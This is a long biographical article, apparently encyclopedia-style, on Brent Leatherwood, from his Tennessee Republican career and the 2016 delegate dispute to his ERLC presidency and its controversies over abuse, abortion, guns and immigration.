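# Brent Leatherwood: from Tennessee Republican politics to the presidency of the Southern Baptist ERLC

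## The Southern Baptist policy office and Leatherwood's career in Republican politics, to 2016

Brent Leatherwood is a former Republican Party official who led the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy office of the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), from September 2021 to July 2025. He was acting president for a year before the trustees elected him president in September 2022. During his tenure, some Southern Baptists tried repeatedly to abolish the ERLC. In July 2024 the chairman of its board announced that Leatherwood had been dismissed, but the board's executive committee retracted the announcement the next day. Christianity Today reported that the chairman had acted on his own.

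Leatherwood's background was also unusual for the post. He came to the ERLC after twelve years in campaigns, legislative offices and party work, and he was a deacon at his Nashville church, not a pastor. When he resigned, Christianity Today (2025) quoted one Southern Baptist who wanted a successor able to deal with pastors and churches, reasoning that the office could always hire policy experts.

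### How Southern Baptists govern the ERLC

The SBC is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Its churches had 12,331,954 members in 2025, according to *Southern Baptists see attendance and baptism gains amid membership declines* (Earls, 2026). Christianity Today (2023) reported that it had 46,614 churches in 2022. Each church governs itself, calling its own pastor and deciding how much to give to the mission boards, seminaries and other institutions that the churches fund together.

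The churches act jointly through messengers, the people they send to vote at an annual meeting. Messengers elect trustees for each institution, and the trustees hire its head. The ERLC's trustees come from nearly 30 states (Rash, *Updated list of ERLC board of trustees*, 2024). They elected the current president, Evan Lenow, at a special meeting in April 2026 (Barkley, *ERLC trustees name Evan Lenow next president*, 2026). The ERLC's bylaws let a small executive committee of trustees remove a president without a full board vote. That committee is separate from the SBC's Executive Committee, which has 86 elected members (Southern Baptist Convention, *2025 Book of Reports*, 2025).

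Messengers also decide the ERLC's assignment, which is written in the Southern Baptist Convention's organization manual. The current assignment dates from 1995, and changing it takes a majority vote of messengers. It directs the office to advise churches on ethics and religious liberty, and to tell government officials and the public where the denomination stands on moral questions. The ERLC cannot make any church hold those positions. A pastor who dislikes an ERLC letter to Congress can ignore it, but the letter still goes out on behalf of Southern Baptists. He can complain to the trustees, help elect different ones, or move at the annual meeting to close the office.

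### Florida, Washington and Nashville, 2003–2013

Leatherwood comes from Chattanooga, Tennessee, but his career began in Florida. He earned a bachelor's degree in political science and government from the University of Central Florida in 2003. The most detailed record of his later career is P2016's *Trump 2016 General Election Campaign Organization, Tennessee*, a reference page on campaign and party staff that dates each of his jobs to the month. Illinois Baptist agrees on the graduation year, and ChurchLeaders' *Interim Leadership Led to Leatherwood’s ERLC Election*, a reprinted Baptist Press article, agrees on the degree and on his three years on Capitol Hill.

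Leatherwood joined the staff of Connie Mack, a Republican congressman from Florida, in December 2004, after two months on a congressional campaign in Fort Myers, and stayed until January 2008. The ERLC later described him as a senior legislative aide who guided Mack's domestic priorities on the House Budget Committee and the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. He then moved to Nashville, where he handled media relations for a public relations firm from April 2008 and worked as a legal analyst from May 2009. P2016, the only source for the two Nashville jobs, does not include either employer's name.

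In March 2010 Leatherwood became campaign manager for Scott DesJarlais, a physician and political newcomer who was trying to unseat Lincoln Davis, a four-term Democrat, in Tennessee's 4th congressional district. John McCain had carried the district by 30 points in the 2008 presidential election, but Davis had the endorsements of the National Rifle Association and National Right to Life, and national Republicans kept DesJarlais in the lowest of their three tiers of recruits. In August DesJarlais trailed by 4 points in his own campaign's poll and by 11 in Davis's.

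In September, Roll Call obtained papers from DesJarlais's 2001 divorce in which his former wife accused him of harassment, intimidation and physical abuse. Roll Call's *Old Divorce File Riles Tennessee* (2010) reported that Leatherwood, speaking for the campaign, called the accusations false and said the court had ruled that there was "no validity to any of them". In support, he said that the final decree addressed neither of the former wife's motions and found neither party at fault. But a court that leaves a motion unaddressed has not ruled on whether its allegations are true. Leatherwood then accused Davis of running a "gutter campaign" to hide his support for the agenda of Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House.

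DesJarlais won in November, in what WPLN News called a Republican wave, and opened his victory speech with a line about firing Pelosi. Given that wave and McCain's easy win in the district, it is hard to tell from the result how much Leatherwood contributed as manager. The win led to his next job, as communications director for the Republican majority in the Tennessee House of Representatives from February 2011 to January 2013.

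### Executive director of the state party

The Tennessee Republican Party announced on December 19, 2012, that it had hired Leatherwood as executive director, and he started in January. He replaced Adam Nickas, who had left for a lobbying firm, according to the Associated Press' *Leatherwood named executive director of Tenn. GOP*. The party's chairman, Chris Devaney, said Leatherwood's knowledge of Congress and the state legislature would be key to the 2014 elections.

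American state parties have elected leaders and paid staff. In Tennessee, a State Executive Committee votes on party business and a chairman leads the party in public, while the executive director manages the staff. The staff turn out voters, support candidates, supply information to the press and carry out the party's procedures. For example, the bylaws required them to help ensure that convention delegates were selected properly and on time. Leatherwood was executive director under two chairmen, Devaney and, from April 2015, Ryan Haynes, a state legislator from Knoxville. He also spoke for the party to reporters.

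The usual measure of Leatherwood's success as the Tennessee Republican Party's executive director comes from the ERLC, his next employer. Its 2017 press release, *Russell Moore appoints former Tennessee GOP executive director, Brent Leatherwood*, credits the party under his guidance with helping to elect over 800 candidates, the most in any four years of its history. By 2022 Baptist Press was describing the total more cautiously, as "believed to be the most", in a passage that Baptist News Global quoted.

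The number is evidence that Republicans won a great many offices in Tennessee in those years, but not of how many of the winners needed the party's help, let alone Leatherwood's. The ERLC did not name the winners, say how many candidates lost or define "helped". An incumbent's win in a safe seat would count as much as an upset, and many seats were safe. Republicans held 74 of the 99 seats in the Tennessee House around the time Leatherwood left.

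### The delegate dispute of April 2016

The best-documented episode of his tenure is a quarrel with Donald Trump's presidential campaign over 14 seats at the Republican National Convention. In the spring of 2016 Trump led the race for the nomination but did not yet have the 1,237 delegates he needed. If he fell short on the first ballot, the convention would vote again, and his delegates would eventually be free to vote for someone else. Campaigns therefore fought over who the delegates were as well as how many each candidate had. Miller (2016) reported that, a week after the Tennessee dispute, rivals placed dozens of their own loyalists in seats pledged to Trump in several other states.

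Tennessee had 58 delegates, and its primary on March 1 fixed how many each candidate received. Each of the nine congressional districts awarded three. The other 31 went to candidates with more than 20 percent of the statewide vote, in proportion to their votes:

statewide delegates = 31 × candidate's votes ÷ votes for all qualifying candidates

Trump won 333,180 of the 725,925 qualifying votes, which entitled him to 14.2 delegates. The party rounded fractions up, starting with the leader, so he received 15. Ted Cruz's 9.03 became 10, and Marco Rubio, who had since left the race, received the remaining six. This arithmetic comes from The Green Papers' *Tennessee Republican Presidential Nominating Process*. The table combines it with the division of the 14 appointed seats that Haynes gave to CNN, in a report carried by GantNews.

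| Candidate | Statewide vote | District delegates | Statewide delegates | Total | Appointed seats within the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 38.9% | 18 | 15 | 33 | 6 |
| Cruz | 24.7% | 6 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Rubio | 21.2% | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| All | | 27 | 31 | 58 | 14 |

Voters elected 41 of the delegates, and three party leaders had seats automatically. The State Executive Committee appointed the last 14 at a meeting in Nashville on April 2. Ballotpedia's *RNC delegate guidelines from Tennessee, 2016* reproduces the bylaw, under which the committee chose "with the advice of the respective Presidential campaigns" and so was free to reject a name. The Green Papers paraphrases the rule as requiring the campaigns' consent, which would have given Trump a veto, but the bylaw's own wording is the better guide.

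Darren Morris, Trump's state director, alleged that Haynes had agreed that Wednesday to seven names for Trump's appointed seats, but that a later list replaced several of them with people Morris called "anti-Trump", NBC Bay Area reported. Dan Scavino, the campaign's social media director, accused the party of trying to "STEAL your vote" and tweeted Haynes's cell phone number. Dozens of Trump supporters protested outside the meeting. The campaign was unclear about how many appointees it distrusted. Morris objected to at least two over old social media posts, according to NewsChannel 5's *2016 TNGOP Delegates Confirmed Amid Controversy*. Barry Bennett, a senior Trump adviser, spoke of five "pretend delegates" in NBC News Clone's *Trump Campaign Alleges 'Theft' as Tenn. GOP Picks Delegates*, a copy of an NBC News report.

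Leatherwood denied the central charge. "There was never an agreement," he told CNN in a statement that GantNews published, "especially after" the Trump campaign had spoken dismissively of the party's process and of one of its female members. The addition muddied the denial, because an insult might end a tentative understanding but has no bearing on whether one had existed. Haynes also said he had made no promise, which leaves Morris's word against theirs.

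The party had a stronger case on procedure. Leatherwood said it had consulted all three campaigns, and Haynes pointed out that the committee voted on the slate as a whole, so every name had to be acceptable to its members. One of Trump's choices had sued the party three years earlier. Leatherwood called the result "a really good compromise" and cited the 40 votes for it as proof. Those votes showed that the committee was content, but the people complaining were outside the room.

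Tennessee law bound every delegate for two ballots, and for up to two more if the candidate kept 20 percent of the convention vote, as a front-runner probably would have. Much of the alarm rested on the mistaken belief that Trump's delegates could abandon him on the third ballot. The campaign had better reason to worry about the committees that write the convention's rules, since the law bound delegates only in their votes for a nominee. Bennett raised that danger too. Tennessee's two seats on the Rules Committee went to Betty Cannon and John Ryder. Ballotpedia's *Republican delegates from Tennessee, 2016* lists both as Trump delegates.

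The meeting left the division of delegates as the primary had determined it: 33 for Trump, 16 for Cruz and nine for Rubio (Associated Press 2016). NBC reported that Trump was due seven of the appointed seats, while Haynes counted six, but Trump's total was 33 on either count. The Washington Examiner's *Trump team alleges delegate-stealing plot in Tennessee* noted that choosing delegates with an eye to later ballots was legal. On the text of the bylaws, the Tennessee party stayed within its powers, but the Trump delegates it sent to Cleveland included people his campaign had not wanted.

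Leatherwood told NBC that a campaign "fretting" about later ballots might understand that it would not win the nomination. Trump won the nomination on the first ballot on July 19. A week earlier, he had about 1,542 delegates, according to Ballotpedia's *Larry Sims*.

### TEN_GOP

Throughout 2016, a Russian operation impersonated the Tennessee Republican Party on Twitter. The Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-linked company that paid people to post under false identities, had opened the account @TEN_GOP in November 2015. Its posts spread conspiracy theories about Hillary Clinton and Muslims, and readers often took them for the party's own. The account reached at least 136,000 followers, ten times as many as the party's real one, according to BuzzFeed News' *Twitter Was Warned Repeatedly About This Fake Account*. Federal prosecutors later indicted 13 Russians, and WBIR reported that the indictment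 described the account's use in August 2016 to promote claims of voter fraud by Democrats.

Leatherwood had moved to the ERLC by October 2017, when Russian journalists exposed the account. He said then that state Republicans had asked Twitter "multiple times" to shut it down and that the company had waited until months after the election (Sisk, 2017, *Former Top Tennessee Republican Says He Tried To Stop Prominent Alt-Right Twitter*). He called the account "anti-American" and wrote that Americans should be alarmed at "how easily our differences can be weaponized & exploited".

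The party's emails support his count of the requests. They record complaints on September 17, 2016, March 1, 2017 and August 14, 2017, but only the first came during his tenure, ten months after the account appeared and seven weeks before the presidential election.

Mike Stewart, a Democratic state representative, thought this response was far too little. He asked the state attorney general to investigate and said the party should have denounced the account at a press conference, according to NewsChannel 5's *Lawmaker Calls For Investigation Of GOP's Actions On Russian Twitter Account*. Michael Sullivan, Leatherwood's former deputy and successor, replied that the party had taken the author for "a guy in his basement" and had not wanted to reward him with publicity. He said nobody knew of the Russian link until late 2017. That answers the charge that the party helped a foreign operation, but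 the party knew by September 2016 that a stranger was using its name, and it could have told voters so without knowing who he was. Only Twitter could close the account, and it did so 11 months after the first complaint.

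## From ERLC staff member to president, 2017–2022

The ERLC announced on January 25, 2017, that it had hired Leatherwood as director of strategic partnerships. He was to build coalitions with other groups, mobilize supporters and advise the office on its state and national policy goals. In the press release, he said he had realized that "politics flows downstream from culture", so he had to be "active upstream" to make a difference.

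Baptist News Global reported that he had run for chairman of the Tennessee party in 2016 and lost, in a race marked by division over Trump. That defeat may also have been a reason to leave. The new job was still close to politics. His hiring coincided with the ERLC's first national online advertising campaign, which aimed to end federal funding for Planned Parenthood, the country's largest abortion provider. Representative Diane Black, the interim chair of the House Budget Committee, and Senator Bob Corker, both Tennessee Republicans, praised the appointment. Matt Pinnell of the Republican National Committee took it as a sign that the ERLC's president, Russell Moore, was "serious about raising the profile of this organization".

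### Russell Moore's conflict over Trump

Moore had few Republican allies at the time. A theologian and former seminary dean, he had led the ERLC since 2013 and had opposed Trump since 2015, when he called him an "arrogant huckster". Trump responded by calling Moore "a nasty guy with no heart", according to Religion News Service's *Russell Moore, Baptist ethicist and Trump critic, to leave ERLC for Christianity*. In 2016 Moore suggested voting for a third-party or write-in candidate, but exit polls showed that 80 percent of white evangelicals voted for Trump. Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas and a Southern Baptist pastor, said he was "utterly stunned" that Southern Baptists were paying Moore "to insult them", WGBH (2016) reported.

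Churches pay for the ERLC and their other shared institutions through a common fund, the Cooperative Program. Three weeks after Leatherwood was hired, Prestonwood Baptist Church near Dallas began holding its contributions in escrow, according to Christianity Today's *Trump Adviser's Megachurch Withholds Major Donation from SBC* (2017). Its pastor, Jack Graham, sat on Trump's evangelical advisory board and had complained of Moore's "disrespectfulness" toward Trump's supporters. Graham later wrote that the decision was "a leadership question" and had never been about Trump, Christianity Today reported. Other churches objected to a court brief in which the ERLC defended a New Jersey Islamic society's right to build a mosque. Moore apologized and said he had never meant to criticize everyone who voted for Trump.

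Nine months before Moore hired him, Leatherwood had been quarreling with the Trump campaign in the national press. That made him an odd choice if Moore meant the hiring of a Republican official as a peace offering.

In 2017, the SBC's Executive Committee studied the effect of churches withholding money and found it was small. Christianity Today's *ERLC Shifts Staff as Three Longtime Leaders Move On* (2020) put the share of churches withholding funds at less than .0016 percent, which would be less than one church. The figure is probably a proportion mislabeled as a percentage, since .0016 of the SBC's churches is about 75.

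In February 2020 the Executive Committee formed a second task force under its chairman, Mike Stone, a Georgia pastor. The ERLC's trustees called the move "unwarranted, divisive, and disrespectful." The ERLC Study Task Force (2021) sent a questionnaire to the state conventions, the regional bodies that collect churches' gifts and forward part of them to the SBC. Fifteen replied, representing 60 percent of the churches. Pastors in their states complained of Moore's open opposition to a presidential candidate, of the ERLC's stance on immigration, and of harsher criticism for conservative politicians than for liberal ones. One convention had verified that churches withheld $1,147,000 because of the ERLC. Another reported that 46 churches had left over the ERLC's direction and verified $217,000 a year in lost giving.

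Those two sums come to about 0.3 percent of the $462 million that churches gave through all the state conventions. Several other conventions suffered little or no harm. The larger estimates included churches that were only considering a cut or that had wider worries about liberal drift. National Review (2021) noted that the task force did not name the states that replied, and called the omission significant because some states have chapters of the Conservative Baptist Network, a faction generally opposed to Moore. The task force still called the ERLC a "significant distraction" from Southern Baptists' mission, a phrase quoted in the title of Word&Way's *SBC Report Calls Never-Trumper Russell Moore’s Agency a ‘Significant Distraction’*.

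The critics had a stronger case about a brief that the ERLC filed in a federal appeals court in August 2020, in a lawsuit against an SBC mission board. The brief described the SBC as a "hierarchy" with a governing body over its various groups of churches. Because SBC churches are self-governing, this was an error about doctrine as well as structure. The ERLC admitted in December that the description was inaccurate, but the task force alleged that it had known this before filing.

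Moore announced on May 18, 2021, that he was leaving for Christianity Today, the magazine that published much of the reporting on the ERLC. He later became its editor in chief. In a May 31 letter on ERLC letterhead, he told SBC president J.D. Greear that sexual abuse was "just below the surface of so much of the controversy". He accused leaders of the Executive Committee of obstructing reform and of bullying a survivor. He wrote that they had created the task force to intimidate him after a speaker at an ERLC conference described how that survivor had been treated.

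The order of events fits Moore's account of the 2020 task force, which followed the conference by a few months, but not the start of the conflict. The conflict began over Trump, and the dispute over abuse later made it worse. Prestonwood withheld its money in 2017, and the ERLC began its campaign against abuse in 2018.

### Chief of staff, then acting president

Leatherwood rose as the people above him left. Between October 2019 and April 2020, three of Moore's earliest appointees took jobs elsewhere. The ERLC said their departures were unrelated to the scrutiny it faced. On April 27, 2020, Moore promoted his chief of staff, Daniel Patterson, to executive vice president and gave Leatherwood Patterson's old job, according to the Biblical Recorder, a Baptist newspaper.

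Accounts of Leatherwood's titles differ. Christianity Today's *ERLC Names New President* (2022) lists him as vice president of external affairs under Moore and chief of staff under Patterson. But the magazine's May 2020 report shows that he was already chief of staff a year before Moore left. By September 2021 he was also vice president, and ERLC's official biography, *Brent Leatherwood*, lists the two titles together.

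Patterson became acting president when Moore's resignation took effect on June 1, 2021, and held the post for three months. Wingfield (2021) reported in *Three months after Russell Moore’s departure, interim leader of ERLC likely leaving* that Patterson was in line for a job at a Texas church whose pastor had preceded him as the ERLC's executive vice president. The ERLC's vice president for public policy had left in July. The Biblical Recorder (2021) reported that the trustees met in Nashville on September 14 and 15 and made Leatherwood acting president.

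Leatherwood kept a lower profile than Moore. He seldom appeared on national news programs and did not write newspaper editorials, according to Illinois Baptist. He also worked to keep the trustees better informed, which addressed a complaint about Moore's later years. The ERLC revived a lapsed meeting with the state conventions' ethics leaders. In June 2022, messengers rejected a motion to defund the ERLC after Leatherwood asked them to do so.

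### The response to sexual abuse

The largest task Leatherwood took over came from two votes at the June 2021 annual meeting. Messengers ordered an outside investigation of how the Executive Committee had handled abuse. Separately, Todd Benkert, an Indiana pastor, moved that the ERLC hire a firm to audit abuse across the denomination. Christianity Today (2021) reported that Benkert thought an audit through the ERLC had the best chance "to actually be completed and not die somewhere along the way".

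Messengers referred Benkert's motion to the ERLC, and its trustees accepted it at the same meeting where Leatherwood became acting president. They set aside an initial $250,000. Under the motion, churches, victims and witnesses would report voluntarily, and the ERLC would present final results in 2024.

The investigation of the Executive Committee finished first, in May 2022, when Guidepost Solutions, the firm that conducted it, issued a 288-page report. Christianity Today reported that the investigators found the committee's leaders generally kept allegations within an inner circle, "took no action to address these allegations" and "almost always" focused on protecting the SBC from legal liability. The investigators also found that leaders had censored ERLC materials describing an abuse "crisis", which supports part of Moore's letter. Leatherwood urged Southern Baptists not "to react defensively"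 and wrote that churches and institutions must make survivors confident that they will be heard.

The ERLC's own audit stalled. In February 2022 its trustees had chosen Guidepost to conduct it, but in June the firm posted a message supporting gay and transgender rights, which alarmed many Southern Baptists. In *ERLC Trustees Hear From New President, Discuss Sexual Abuse Assessment*, Strode (2022) reported that a trustee's motion to reopen the bidding failed that September. Leatherwood had advised the board to wait until the SBC's abuse reform task force had created a planned database. Survivors were frustrated by the slow pace of reform generally, and he told CBN that "this isn't just a simple fix" and that Southern Baptists were "in this for the long haul".

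The reform task force asked the ERLC to pause the audit, and in March 2024 the trustees gave the task force the $250,000 (Baptist Standard, *ERLC approves funds for abuse reform task force*). Leatherwood said the transfer was in line with the 2021 motion. That is hard to accept, because Benkert had asked for an independent audit, whereas the task force's job was to carry out reforms. Leatherwood had good reason to defer to a body that messengers had charged with the work, but the audit lost its money a few months before its final report was due.

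### The search and the vote

The search for a permanent president began in July 2021 under Todd Howard, an Arkansas pastor and ERLC trustee. His committee wanted someone "pastoral in heart" and "appropriately educated", preferably with a doctorate or a law degree, according to the Biblical Recorder. Leatherwood had never been a pastor and had only a bachelor's degree. Howard told the trustees that Leatherwood "did not check two boxes in particular", the Biblical Recorder reported, and the committee did not consider him at first.

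The other candidacies then failed. Howard said that doors closed for some people and others withdrew. He compared the search to 1 Samuel 16, in which God passes over seven of Jesse's sons before the prophet Samuel anoints the youngest, David, as king. After Leatherwood's final interviews, the committee agreed unanimously on a nominee "for the first time in this process". The trustees elected him unanimously by secret ballot on September 13, 2022, 14 months after the search began.

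The comparison with David was flattering, but Howard's account makes clear that the committee had looked elsewhere first. The committee changed its mind because of Leatherwood's year in charge, which Howard called "more compelling than advanced degrees".

The ERLC published endorsements of Leatherwood when it announced the result. Richard Land, its president from 1988 to 2013, said that Leatherwood had led "wisely and courageously" through a tumultuous period. Bart Barber, the SBC's president, valued Leatherwood's affection for Southern Baptists and thought he could speak to them "as a brother" as well as for them. Bill Lee, the Republican governor of Tennessee, said he could think of "no one better" for the job, which he described as a form of Christian service in politics. The leaders of the SBC's National African American Fellowship praised Leatherwood's sensitivity to the experiences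 of a diverse denomination.

The ERLC gathered these statements itself, so they can't be used to gauge opinion among Southern Baptists at large. The Fellowship's support still mattered. In 2017 Christianity Today had expected that Moore's removal would anger Black Southern Baptists, and now their leaders were backing a man Moore had hired and promoted. Moore wrote that the ERLC "could not have made a better choice", which was unlikely to win over his critics. One of them, Tom Ascol, a candidate for SBC president that year, had already called for Leatherwood's dismissal over abortion.

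### A policy professional in a theologian's post

Land and Moore were both theologians. The case for choosing a non-theologian rested on the president's regular work, which includes running a staff, dealing with legislators and holding coalitions together. The search committee had left room for such a candidate by counting political science and law as relevant education and using "a proven unifier" to mean a coalition-builder, according to The Baptist Paper's *Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission presidential search committee chair requests prayer* (2021). Howard called Leatherwood "well-read, self-taught" and said he could hire others to meet specific needs.

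In 2025, one Southern Baptist made the reverse argument, that the ERLC should choose a president able to deal with pastors and hire policy experts to work for him. Either kind of president can hire people with the knowledge he lacks, but he has to win the churches' trust himself, and a pastor or seminary professor starts with an advantage there. Moore's experience shows that this advantage can count for little. He had the academic training that Leatherwood lacked, and large churches still withheld money because of him. In 2022 the trustees had reason to prefer Leatherwood, who had just spent a year repairing relations with the state conventions and with the board itself.

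Leatherwood's party background could also have raised the worry that the ERLC would become an arm of the Republican Party. Two days after his election, he told reporters that he hoped Southern Baptists would vote to protect life, religious liberty and marriage. But he said it was "not my role to bind anyone's conscience" (Baptist Standard, *ERLC president says he won't tell Christians how to vote*, 2022).

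The ERLC formally installed Leatherwood on March 20, 2023, at Brentwood Baptist Church, outside Nashville. Land warned him by video that if he did the job right, "sooner or later you're going to make everybody unhappy". In his speech, which appears in The Baptist Paper's *‘Never without hope’* (2023), Leatherwood said cooperation among Baptists was under strain. He blamed unnamed "figures and voices" who wanted attention and followers, even at the expense of that cooperation.

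## What Leatherwood argued for as president, and the objections

Leatherwood set out his positions most fully in *2025 Public Policy Agenda* (Leatherwood and Daniel, 2025), his last annual list of goals for Congress, the White House and the courts. Leatherwood and Daniel put abortion first. They also asked for a cap on payday loan interest, equal sentences for crack and powder cocaine, and permanent legal status for immigrants brought to the country as children by their parents. After nearly every item, they cited a resolution that messengers had passed at an annual meeting. The citations did little to settle the most contested issues, because messengers had often endorsed a general aim without specifying how to achieve it.

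### Abortion

Leatherwood was "committed to ending abortion entirely" and accepted partial bans in the meantime. The ERLC's agenda backed one bill to ban abortion from 20 weeks after fertilization and another to ban it once a heartbeat is detectable. It also opposed public money for in vitro fertilization, which Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign, because clinics may be storing as many as a million embryos.

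Abortion abolitionists want the law to treat abortion as homicide and allow the woman to be prosecuted. They start from a premise Leatherwood shared, that an unborn child is a person of the same worth as anyone else, and reason that the law should protect that child as it does a newborn. They argue that a statute that punishes the doctor but exempts the mother gives the unborn less protection than everyone else, violating both the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection and the Bible's commands against partiality. In June 2021, messengers adopted much of this reasoning in a resolution, *On Abolishing Abortion*, that called abortion murder and called for it to be punished equally under the law. The agenda's chapter on abortion never mentions this resolution, though it cites another from the same meeting, on federal funding, four times.

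In May 2022, Leatherwood and the leaders of dozens of other anti-abortion groups signed an open letter to state legislators opposing any law that would punish women for having abortions. They described the women as victims who needed compassion and support. Louisiana legislators were then debating a bill that would have let prosecutors charge women with homicide, and the state House removed that provision the same month.

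The letter's answer is persuasive when a partner or parents pressured the woman, but weaker when she chose freely. Abolitionists reply that homicide law already lets judges and juries consider coercion. Opponents of prosecution also argue that women who fear prison will not testify against illegal providers.

Abortion pills have intensified the dispute. They accounted for 63 percent of abortions in 2023, and when a prescriber in another state mails them, a ban that covers only providers may leave local prosecutors with no one they can charge. Leatherwood wanted to cut off the supply, so he asked the Trump administration to enforce the Comstock Act, a federal law against mailing abortion materials, and to reverse the rules that allow prescription without an in-person examination. He and Daniel wrote that one in five women who take mifepristone, the main abortion drug, have serious complications.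 That figure is hard to reconcile with the trials summarized on the drug's federal label, in which fewer than 1 percent of women needed hospital admission.

His refusal to support prosecution "proved unpopular with a vocal segment of Southern Baptists," according to Baptist Standard's *Leatherwood resigns as president of the ERLC*. Southern Baptists agreed on defunding Planned Parenthood, and Leatherwood and Daniel wanted no federal, state or local money to reach it. Two decisions in the summer of 2025 brought that goal closer. On June 26 the Supreme Court ruled in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood* that Medicaid patients could not sue South Carolina for excluding the organization from the program, which pays for poorer Americans' health care. On July 4 Trump signed a budget law that barred federal Medicaid payments to large nonprofit abortion providers, including Planned Parenthood, for one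 year, down from the ten the House had first approved.

An ERLC trustee listed the defunding of Planned Parenthood among the advances made under Leatherwood, according to Christianity Today's *ERLC President Steps Down Amid Southern Baptist Discord* (2025). The defunding law was a gain for his side, but it was temporary and covered only Medicaid. Nearly every national anti-abortion group had lobbied for it, so the ERLC's share of the credit cannot be measured. Federal law already kept Medicaid from paying for most abortions, so the lost money had gone to contraception, cancer screening and other care. Leatherwood replied that abortion remained Planned Parenthood's "primary focus" and that pregnancy resource centers, which encourage women to continue their pregnancies, could use the money instead.

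During Leatherwood's presidency, the ERLC placed 40 ultrasound machines in pregnancy centers through its Psalm 139 Project. He also argued for a larger child tax credit, saying that financial insecurity drives some women to abortion.

### Guns after the Covenant School shooting

On March 27, 2023, a week after Leatherwood's installation, a former student killed three nine-year-olds and three adults at the Covenant School in Nashville. Leatherwood's three children were in the building and survived. The shooter had bought the guns legally while under a doctor's care for an emotional disorder, and the shooter's parents thought their child should not have any, according to Christianity Today's *Covenant Families Frustrated by Tennessee's Failure to Pass New Gun Laws* (2023).

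Governor Bill Lee, who had endorsed Leatherwood for the ERLC presidency, asked the legislature for a way to temporarily keep guns from people a court judged dangerous. On April 17 Leatherwood wrote to every Tennessee legislator in support, as a Covenant parent, a gun owner and president of the ERLC. Religion News Service's *SBC official Brent Leatherwood urges Tennessee lawmakers to pass red flag law* quotes his main argument, that disarming a person in distress was "in line with our state's strong commitment to protecting the sanctity of life". He conceded that the law would not stop every shooting but wrote that "it will prevent some, and thereby save innocent lives."

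Lee released a draft bill two days later. Tennessee courts already issued orders of protection in domestic violence cases, and the bill would let them also issue the orders against people who threatened themselves or the public. The procedure below combines ERLC's *Tennessee governor's Order of Protection proposal*, an explainer for churches, with WBIR's reports and WPLN's *Tennessee lawmakers, with urging from Gov. Lee, take up proposal*.

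1. Someone reports a person as dangerous, and the police investigate.
2. If the police find enough evidence, they petition a court. Relatives and doctors cannot file a petition themselves.
3. The court notifies the person and holds a hearing within three to five days. Both sides have lawyers, and medical professionals assess the risk of suicide or homicide.
4. The judge considers alternatives before issuing an order. The person then has 48 hours to give up all guns, either to the police or to a third party such as a relative.
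5. The order lasts up to 180 days and requires mental health treatment. The person can ask for the guns back.

The bill also set penalties for false reports and made it a felony for the third party to return the guns early.

Much of the argument was over whether the bill was a "red flag" law, the usual name for such measures in other states. The ERLC said it was not, because only the police could petition and nobody would lose guns before a hearing. Bearing Arms, a gun-rights site, rejected that distinction in *GOP House rejects TN governor's call for "temporary mental health orders"* (2023), but acknowledged that the bill had "far more due process protections" than most red flag laws. The label mattered because many Republican legislators had promised voters, some in signed pledges, that they would never support a red flag law.

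The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, objected that the state could take guns from someone no court had convicted of a crime or committed to an institution. It added in *Tennessee* (2023) that a judge could issue an order against a person who had not received "actual notice". The ERLC's account does not rule that out, since a court can send a notice that never arrives.

The NRA's better argument was that a 180-day state order might have led to a lifetime federal ban. Federal law permanently bars anyone "adjudicated as a mental defective" from owning guns, and federal regulations define that phrase to include people whom a court finds dangerous because of mental illness. The drafters had added language to prevent a lifetime ban, but a state cannot dictate how federal officials read federal law. The ERLC's explainer did not address the problem.

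The Tennessee Firearms Association made a broader constitutional claim. WKMS's *Tennessee gun lobby throws water on governor's protective order plan* (2023) reported its view that the bill violated *Bruen*, the 2022 Supreme Court decision that requires gun laws to fit the country's historical tradition. Its director, John Harris, said nothing in that ruling authorized "knee-jerk emotional responses to murders". The claim has looked weaker since June 2024, when the court in *United States v. Rahimi* upheld a federal ban on guns for people under domestic violence orders, the model for Lee's bill. But *Rahimi* concerned threats to another person and left open whether a state may disarm someone who is a danger only to himself.

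Democrats, by contrast, objected that the bill was too weak. Representative John Ray Clemmons called it "watered-down", and WPLN described the option of leaving guns with a friend or relative as a dangerous loophole.

Within the SBC, Leatherwood could point to resolutions from 2018 and 2022. In 2018, messengers had asked for "preventative measures" against mass shootings consistent with the Second Amendment. That gave him a mandate to address mass shootings, though not to choose this remedy. Gun laws had not been an ERLC priority, according to Christianity Today's *ERLC President, Covenant Parent Urges Tennessee to Pass Proposed Gun Reform* (2023). Randy Davis, a gun owner who headed the Tennessee Bapt
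 convention's mission board, also wrote to legislators, together with a group of Middle Tennessee pastors.

House Republicans called any red flag law "a non-starter", and the regular session ended in April without a vote. Lee called a special session for August but did not secure a sponsor for his plan. Two Democrats introduced a similar bill, which did not get past a subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *TN HB7112* (2023). A Vanderbilt University poll had found that 72 percent of Tennessee voters, including half of those who called themselves "MAGA Republicans", supported red flag laws. In May 2024 the state barred cities and counties from passing their own red flag laws, as ABC News' *Tennessee Republican leaders threaten to withhold funds* reported.

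It is uncertain whether Lee's law would have prevented the Covenant shooting. A court would have weighed evidence such as the shooter's treatment and the parents' worries, but someone would first have had to go to the police.

### Immigration and refugees

In June 2023, messengers passed a resolution in favor of secure borders and humane treatment of immigrants. Leatherwood called these "twin principles that should never be pitted against one another" in an ERLC press release (2023). He again combined the two in his 2025 agenda, where he asked for more border officers, faster rulings on asylum claims and the detention of violent criminals. He also urged the incoming Trump administration to preserve the refugee program, which had resettled more than 100,000 people in the previous fiscal year, "including many Christian brothers and sisters". He wanted Congress to give priority to Uyghurs and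 Hong Kongers fleeing the Chinese government, and to keep a pathway for religious minorities from Iran and the former Soviet Union.

Critics accused the ERLC of favoring amnesty and cited its part in the Evangelical Immigration Table, a coalition of evangelical groups. Some also questioned the money it received from outside advocacy groups, according to Christianity Daily's *Brent Leatherwood Steps Down as ERLC President, Acting Leader Appointed*. The ERLC denied favoring amnesty.

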